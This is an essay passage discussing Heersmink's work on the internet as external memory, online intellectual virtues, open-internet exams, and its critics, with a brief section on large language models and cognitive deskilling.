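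In 2016, Heersmink wrote that knowledge stored in memory "will always be instrumentally valuable" because access to the internet is never perfect. People forget their phones, lose coverage or run out of battery. On this reasoning, memory is a backup, which people would need less as networks improved. That doesn't explain why a nurse needs her multiplication tables even while her calculator is working.

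A better reply comes from a 2018 paper on education, in which Heersmink and Knight discuss how people decide what to trust. Drawing on the philosopher Santiago Arango-Muñoz, they say that one reason for trusting a claim is that it agrees with what the reader already believes. Someone who reads on Wikipedia that Sydney has 4.92 million inhabitants may accept the figure because they know that Melbourne has about 5 million and that Sydney is about as big. Heersmink and Knight also mention a Google search on what happened to the dinosaurs that returned a creationist answer at the top of the page, which they say could look true to someone unaware of evolutionary history.

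Heersmink and Knight don't want schools to give up unaided skills either. They take up Neil Levy's argument that it matters if calculators and spellcheckers weaken people's own abilities, because these tools make mistakes and being able to work without them is part of intelligence. They also cite research in which students who took notes on laptops tended to copy lectures word for word, which was worse for learning than putting the ideas in their own words. They recommend "a healthy mixture" of analog and digital tools. They think values partly determine what students should know and be able to do unaided, since a society may prize mental arithmetic even if devices could do all its sums.

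This supports a more modest version of the 2016 claim. Heersmink compared search skills with having "a lot of facts" in memory, but the examples require much less. The reader needs a rough idea of Melbourne's size, and the nurse needs to know her multiplication tables but doesn't need to memorize a whole pharmacology handbook. Beyond these basics, practice at searching may well be worth more than learning more facts. Oakley and colleagues could accept much of this, since they think experts can safely offload some details.

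It is still hard to say how large the foundation of knowledge should be. Knowing about evolution helps someone spot a false claim about dinosaurs but not one about a tax rule, and nobody can predict which false claims a pupil will meet later. This is a reason for schools to teach a little about many subjects.

### Why justice requires teaching the skill

Heersmink's last argument in the 2016 paper is about who has these skills. A *positional good* benefits its owner because others lack it. The economist Fred Hirsch, who introduced the idea, wrote that "if everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better". Heersmink says that internet access is no longer a positional good in Western societies, because most people there have it, but the ability to find, judge and combine online information still is, because many people lack it. He concludes that justice requires a society to teach these skills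 so that everyone has them equally, or at least has an equal chance to develop them.

Heersmink quotes Bostrom and Sandberg, who say that most mental abilities are not purely positional, meaning that their benefit does not come only from having an advantage over others. Someone who can recognise a false medical claim is better off however many others can do the same, and is less likely to pass the claim on. This gives Heersmink a stronger argument for teaching the skill widely than fairness alone, because doing so would reduce an unfair advantage and also leave people better off in absolute terms. If the benefit were purely positional, it would disappear once everyone had the skill, though there would still be a reason to teach the people who were left out, since they are worse off than everyone else.

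Differences in background knowledge make equal search skills harder to achieve. If two pupils take the same course in online research, the one who knows much more history and biology will probably get more out of it. A society that wants equal search skills would then have to reduce differences in ordinary knowledge as well.

In a 2017 article for the LSE Business Review, a London School of Economics blog, Heersmink repeats the main argument of the 2016 paper. But he says the question of which skills a society ought to value can't be decided from a "philosophical armchair", and he calls for a public debate.

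### Tools that write and reason

He returned to this demand when large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, became popular. In *Use of large language models might affect our cognitive skills*, a short comment in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Heersmink (2024) warns that these systems can produce sophisticated text or code with little input from the user, and so could weaken people's writing and thinking skills. He says people need to understand this effect and decide whether they want it.

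Heersmink has kept working on the subject. His Tilburg University profile lists a press comment on language models and cognition from September 2023. In March 2026 he gave an online seminar for the University of Exeter, *Large language models and cognitive deskilling*, and in July he spoke at a symposium in Tilburg on *The ethics of large language models and cognitive deskilling*. Deskilling is the loss of a skill that people no longer practise because a machine does the work.

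Heersmink's warning about language models resembles those of the critics he answered in 2016, but it is milder. He says the models could do harm, not that they already have, and he asks for understanding before any decision. He recommended the same order in 2016, though he did not quite follow it himself.

The warning also fits his earlier ranking of skills. A search engine finds pages but leaves much of the comparing and synthesising to the user. A language model can do that too, and then write up the result. Students who have it write their essays therefore miss practice in some of the skills Heersmink ranked above remembered facts. He can consistently hold that search engines were worth some loss of memory but that language models may not be worth a loss of the ability to think and write.

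But his 2016 reasoning could also support the opposite conclusion. He argued that writing made remembering long stories less useful, and that the internet did the same for memorising facts. By the same reasoning, a machine that writes well makes the ability to write a report unaided less useful. If only instrumental value counted, he might have to accept the decline of writing as he accepted the decline of memorised facts.

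One reason to resist this is that people may still have to judge what the machine writes. Oakley and colleagues argue that people who know a subject well can evaluate and improve a model's answers, while beginners risk mistaking the model's fluency for their own understanding. If people learn to judge arguments partly by writing them, they could lose both skills together.

There is still little evidence on how AI affects writing skills. Oakley and colleagues describe a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which people who began writing with ChatGPT had more trouble recalling their own work than people who wrote first and used the AI later. The timing therefore matters for memory, but remembering an essay is not the same as being able to write one. Cash and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that people who use AI for feedback, or treat its output as an example to imitate,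 can do better later without it. The effect on writing skills may therefore depend on whether people use AI to practise or to avoid practising.

The history of writing doesn't settle the question either. According to *The hidden costs for your brain from using ChatGPT*, a 2026 article published by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Heersmink compares concerns about language models to the ancient Greeks' concerns about writing. Socrates may have been right that writing would weaken memory, and people were still better off with it. But writing only took over the storage of thoughts, while a language model can also take over some of the thinking.

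That makes it harder to leave intrinsic value out of the calculation, as Heersmink did in 2016. Far more people would give up remembering train times without regret than would be content to stop working out their own opinions, even if a machine could supply better ones.

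## Can careful users make up for the faults of search engines?

The search skills that Heersmink ranks above remembered facts are useful only if they lead people to the truth. In his 2016 paper, Heersmink concedes three problems with using the internet as an external memory. People can access it less dependably than biological memory, some of its content is false, and search engines can list pages in a misleading order. Site owners can manipulate that order, and Google personalises it based on each user's past searches and location. Personalised results may favour pages that agree with what the user already thinks, and people tend not to question such pages.

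He proposes remedies for the second and third problems. Designers could let users choose how much personalisation they want. He prefers this to abolishing personalisation, which he thinks would be paternalistic. He also cites the philosopher Thomas Simpson's argument that governments should regulate search engines because objectivity is a public good. Academics should explain to the public how search engines work, and schools and universities should teach students to find and judge online information. Most of his later work on the subject concerns this last remedy.

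### Nine virtues and one search

In *A Virtue Epistemology of the Internet*, Heersmink (2018) develops his earlier claim about valuable skills by describing the kind of person who uses them well. *Virtue epistemology* is an approach to the theory of knowledge that evaluates thinkers before their individual beliefs. He adopts the version about intellectual virtues because people learn these traits and schools can teach them.

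Heersmink takes his list of virtues from the philosopher Jason Baehr, who sets a high standard. Virtuous thinkers want the truth for its own sake, enjoy pursuing it, are good at finding it, and can tell which virtue a situation calls for. Each virtue also lies between two vices. An open-minded person, for instance, considers more alternatives than a dogmatic person but fewer than a naive one.

Heersmink's main example is the dinosaur search that he and Knight also mention. When the philosopher Michael Lynch asked Google "What happened to the dinosaurs?", it showed the creationist answer as a "featured snippet", an extract from a web page placed above the ordinary results. According to the snippet, the Bible explains dinosaurs in terms of "thousands of years of history", and people use dinosaurs to "indoctrinate" others with the idea of millions of years. Heersmink says that creationists had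 manipulated Google's algorithms to get this answer to the top.

Baehr sorts his nine virtues into three groups, according to whether they help people start learning, stay on the right track or overcome obstacles.

| Group | Virtue | What it means for the dinosaur search |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Curiosity | Wanting to understand what happened |
| Starting | Intellectual autonomy | Being sceptical about the snippet, the ranking and the search terms Google suggests |
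| Starting | Intellectual humility | Knowing one's own limits and those of the search engine |
| Staying on track | Attentiveness | Ignoring irrelevant links, perhaps with software that blocks distracting sites |
| Staying on track | Intellectual carefulness | Avoiding hasty mistakes, such as reading only the first result |
| Staying on track | Intellectual thoroughness | Comparing sources and trying other search terms |
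| Overcoming obstacles | Open-mindedness | Considering other views, perhaps with personalisation turned off |
| Overcoming obstacles | Intellectual courage | Reading sources that conflict with one's own religious, political or scientific views |
| Overcoming obstacles | Intellectual tenacity | Continuing to look, although the question produced 790,000 results in May 2017 |

Someone who searched like this would probably notice that the snippet differed from most other sources. That would improve on common practice. Heersmink cites an eye-tracking study in which college students preferred links near the top of Google's list even when their summaries were less relevant.

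But most of the virtues just lead users to read more pages, and none is enough to settle which page to believe. Heersmink suggests excluding the word "creationism" from the search or adding "scientific knowledge", which helps only people who already know which side is mistaken. Undecided users must compare the conflicting sites using their "judgement and critical thinking skills", which depend partly on what they already know about science.

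A reviewer of the paper similarly argued that the real challenge is knowing which authorities to defer to. Heersmink replies that thinking for oneself is compatible with asking for advice, as when someone reads a medical page and then asks a doctor whether it is right. This is sensible, but that person then relies on the doctor's knowledge as well as on their own virtues. Heersmink claims only that virtue will "strongly improve" how people look for information, not that it guarantees true beliefs, and he cites no experiment that tests the claim.

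### Who is responsible for false beliefs?

Heersmink holds that people who post information have a responsibility to make sure it is true. Since many of them fail to, readers owe it to themselves to search carefully. The philosophers Boaz Miller and Isaac Record argue that nobody has to do more than is practicable for them, so how much care readers owe depends on their abilities and circumstances.

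The philosopher Judith Simon thinks responsibility online may belong to a whole system of users, companies and algorithms. Heersmink agrees that many people and programs help to produce a page of search results, but he objects that a system is hard to hold accountable. He sees this as another reason for users to develop their virtues. This difficulty is at least as good a reason to hold Google accountable, since the company, unlike its users, can change the ranking.

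Heersmink says Google has responsibilities too. It could explain on the results page how it ranked the results, or show users a diagram of the links between pages. Either would make the results easier to check, but users would still have to check them.

### Exams with internet access

According to figures that Heersmink cites from Jan van Dijk and Alexander van Deursen, only 28% of Europeans learn any of their internet skills in formal education, while 57% teach themselves, mostly by trial and error. He wants schools and universities to teach the online virtues, preferably in separate courses. He adopts a method from the philosopher Heather Battaly, in which teachers explain the virtues, give examples of people who have them, and then let students practise.

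He also wants schools to test these virtues, an idea he developed with the education researcher Simon Knight. In *Distributed learning*, Heersmink and Knight (2018) discuss Danish school exams in which students could use most of the internet, but not sites that let them communicate with each other. Denmark began with a pilot study and then extended the scheme. In Danish language exams, students might have to interpret political speeches, documentaries and film clips. In mathematics, they could look up formulas and check their results on calculation websites, but they had to know which formulas to look for.

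Heersmink and Knight distinguish three ways examiners can treat a tool. They can allow it as a temporary crutch, test the student and the tool together because the tool is essential to the ability, or remove it to see how the student copes. The last two correspond to testing the pilot with and without the checklist. A Danish student who looks up a date they should have learned is using the internet as a crutch, whereas one who finds and interprets unfamiliar sources is showing the ability the exam is meant to test. Heersmink wants exams with internet access to supplement traditional ones, which would still test what students know unaided.

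An exam can test whether students search well, but it can hardly test whether they are virtuous in Baehr's sense. Students who compare five sources only to get a better grade don't want the truth for its own sake, and they may stop comparing sources once nobody is grading them. Heersmink and Knight also report no evidence on whether the Danish exams made students better at judging sources.

### Is it better to change the internet?

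Paul Smart, a researcher at the University of Southampton who has written with Heersmink, thinks this approach puts too much emphasis on the individual. In *(Fake?) News Alert* (2018), he accepts that people need some discernment online and does not object to teaching it. But he doubts that teaching virtue is feasible, and argues that making the internet safer is just as important as helping people cope with its dangers.

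One of his examples is blockchain, which stores data in linked records so that nobody can alter one without breaking the chain. Climate sensor readings stored this way would be very hard to falsify later. Smart acknowledges that blockchain doesn't make the stored information true. It would preserve a creationist page as faithfully as a scientific one, so it wouldn't have helped with the dinosaur search.

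He also points out that large numbers of users can make a system more reliable. Google's PageRank algorithm ranks a page partly by how many other pages link to it, and gives more weight to links from highly ranked pages. This makes it hard for one person to push a page to the top. The dinosaur snippet suggests that a determined group could still do it.

Smart's best evidence is a 2013 study by Aniko Hannak and colleagues, who found that personalisation altered only 11.7% of search results, mostly those lower down the list. If so, the students' habit of clicking on the top results partly protects them from personalisation. It also leaves them more exposed to pages that someone has manipulated into first place. The study is therefore a good reason to worry less about personalisation, but not about ranking in general.

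Personalisation might benefit a group even where it makes individuals more biased. Smart uses the term *mandevillian intelligence* for the idea that the faults of individuals can make a group think better. If search engines direct people towards different ideas, the group may explore more possibilities and be less likely to settle on one too early. Smart presents this as a possibility that needs research. The benefit also seems to depend on people eventually sharing and comparing what they have found, which they may not do if each sees only pages they agree with.

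Smart's last argument is a thought experiment about an internet that contains no falsehoods. Paul believes everything he reads there, while Sophia checks it carefully. Paul's beliefs are all true, and he could not easily have gone wrong, but they are not true because of any intellectual virtue of his. Smart thinks Paul still has knowledge, so knowledge does not require intellectual virtue. Sophia may even end up with fewer true beliefs than Paul, because checking takes time.

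Heersmink's paper already contains an answer to this argument. He says his aim is practical, and he claims only that virtue makes true beliefs more likely on the actual internet, not that people need virtue to know something. Paul's case does not contradict that claim. Heersmink also assigns duties to designers, lawmakers and Google, so he does not rely on users alone. But he has no answer to the evidence that personalisation has a small effect, or to the suggestion that it might benefit groups. He also does not show that teaching virtue would achieve more than spending the same effort on better search engines.

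The dinosaur search shows how much a company can change. Smart and Clowes (2021), in *Intellectual Virtues and Internet-Extended Knowledge*, repeated the search in October 2020. Google's top answer was now that the dinosaurs died out about 65.5 million years ago, and the creationist passage had fallen to the middle of the second page. They got a similar answer on a newly installed system with no search history, so personalisation was probably not the reason. Google also answered all ten of their history questions correctly, although they admit that ten are too few to generalise from.

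In *Revisiting Online Intellectual Virtues* (2021), the philosopher Lukas Schwengerer defends Heersmink's approach. He concedes that old examples of bad results are weak evidence, since Google tends to change its algorithms soon after someone publicises a problem. But he argues that people would need intellectual virtues even on a reliable internet. Carefulness lies between believing too quickly and doubting too much, and someone who distrusts a reliable encyclopedia misses many truths. On this view, Sophia's constant checking is not virtuous if she has good evidence that her sources are safe.

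This saves the concept of virtue, but it makes special lessons less urgent, because careless users will suffer less harm as the internet becomes safer. Smart and Clowes also worry that talk of virtue makes individuals responsible for problems that governments and wealthy technology companies could solve.

Schwengerer came to take this worry more seriously. In Cardiff University's *Intellectual Virtues Online* (2025), he compares calls for virtuous users with the American car industry's early 20th-century campaign against jaywalking, which shifted the blame for accidents from cars to careless pedestrians. He adds that some vices are hard to notice in oneself. Conspiracy theorists, for example, often think they are being careful and open-minded. He still wants schools to teach the virtues, along with new laws and changes to the platforms.

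### Is a search engine part of the mind?

Heersmink's advice is also a problem for the theory of extended cognition. Otto automatically accepts what he reads in his notebook, and Clark later wrote that information in an extended mind should "not usually be subject to critical scrutiny". But a virtuous user scrutinises what a search engine finds. In *Online Intellectual Virtues and the Extended Mind*, Schwengerer (2020) concludes that, on Clark and Chalmers's account, Google cannot be part of a person's mind if they use it virtuously.

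He illustrates this with two museum workers who have poor memories and look up historical events on their phones. Gotto carelessly repeats whatever he finds on the first sites listed, while Sgotto takes longer to compare the results and choose the most promising. Under Clark and Chalmers's conditions for an extended mind, Google is part of Gotto's mind but not of Sgotto's.

Someone might object that people rarely scrutinise their own memories, so if the web works like memory, Sgotto has no need to scrutinise it either. Schwengerer replies that planting a false belief in someone's brain is hard, whereas writing a false entry in Otto's notebook takes only seconds and manipulating a website is relatively easy. A careful person takes this difference into account.

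Schwengerer's solution is to replace Clark and Chalmers's yes-or-no test with Heersmink's dimensions of integration. Sgotto scores low on trust, but he always has his phone with him, uses Google constantly and can do things with it that he otherwise couldn't. Google can therefore be considerably integrated into his thinking. Schwengerer admits that checking takes effort, so Sgotto also scores lower on both kinds of transparency. Since the framework sets no threshold, it can describe how Google is integrated into Sgotto's thinking without settling whether Google is part of his mind.

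Smart and Clowes object that other dimensions besides trust also conflict with virtue. A highly individualised search engine may give biased results, and people tend to judge information as true when it is easy to process. Some of the features that join a person closely to a tool may therefore also mislead them.

Schwengerer answers that these features do harm only by making people trust the tool too much. Users who trusted it the right amount could safely let the other dimensions rise, although he concedes that this may be hard in practice. His answer works for information that seems true because it is easy to read. It works less well for personalisation, because Google can also leave out pages, and being suspicious of the results on the screen doesn't reveal the missing ones.

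Smart and Clowes would have people use the virtues earlier, to find out which systems are reliable and for what purposes. After that, people could accept the answers automatically, much as they stop checking up on a friend they have good reason to trust. Schwengerer welcomes this as a first step but thinks people also need virtue while they use the system. The history of the dinosaur search supports him, because a search engine can change without its users noticing. Smart and Clowes themselves say that people should be cautious with a system whose reliability varies.

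Heersmink had already set out his own position in *Cognition and the Web* (2018), written with the philosopher John Sutton. They think it is more useful to study how closely people are integrated with particular sites than to ask whether the web as a whole is part of the mind. For a typical college student, they rate integration with Wikipedia as low to medium, with the film database IMDb as medium, and with Google Search as medium to high. They conclude that most websites are *scaffolding*, which supports thinking without being part of it. Online calendars, notes and shopping lists are better candidates for extended cognition, because people write the entries themselves and consult them later.

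This also lets them answer an objection by the philosopher David Ludwig. In *Extended cognition and the explosion of knowledge* (2014), he argues that theories like Clark and Chalmers's imply that people with mobile internet have millions of beliefs about things they have never looked up, such as the birth dates of Moroccan politicians. Heersmink and Sutton avoid this result because most readers only take information from Wikipedia and do not adapt it to their own needs, so it is not integrated closely enough to count.

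They also doubt that the web is a partner in a shared memory, as some psychologists have suggested. In one study, a married couple tried to recall a show they had seen on their honeymoon. The wife remembered that John Hanson was in it, which prompted the husband to remember the title, *Desert Song*. Google can suggest search terms, but it has no shared experience to draw on and doesn't depend on the user to help it remember.

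Heersmink and Sutton's account of trust reduces the conflict that Schwengerer describes. They allow that people can come to trust information either without thinking about it or after evaluating it, so Sgotto could trust the page he finally chooses as much as Gotto trusts the first one he sees. But Google's high score for trust rests on the assumption that most students don't evaluate its ranking. If Heersmink's lessons succeeded, students would trust the ranking less, and Google would be less closely integrated with their thinking.

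That is no objection to the lessons, since their purpose is to help people find the truth, but it complicates the argument for the Danish exams. Heersmink and Knight defend the exams partly by arguing that knowledge can extend beyond the brain. By Heersmink and Sutton's standards, however, most of the websites that students consult are only scaffolding. Heersmink also argues, more simply, that schools should test whether students can find and judge information online because they will have to do so for the rest of their lives.
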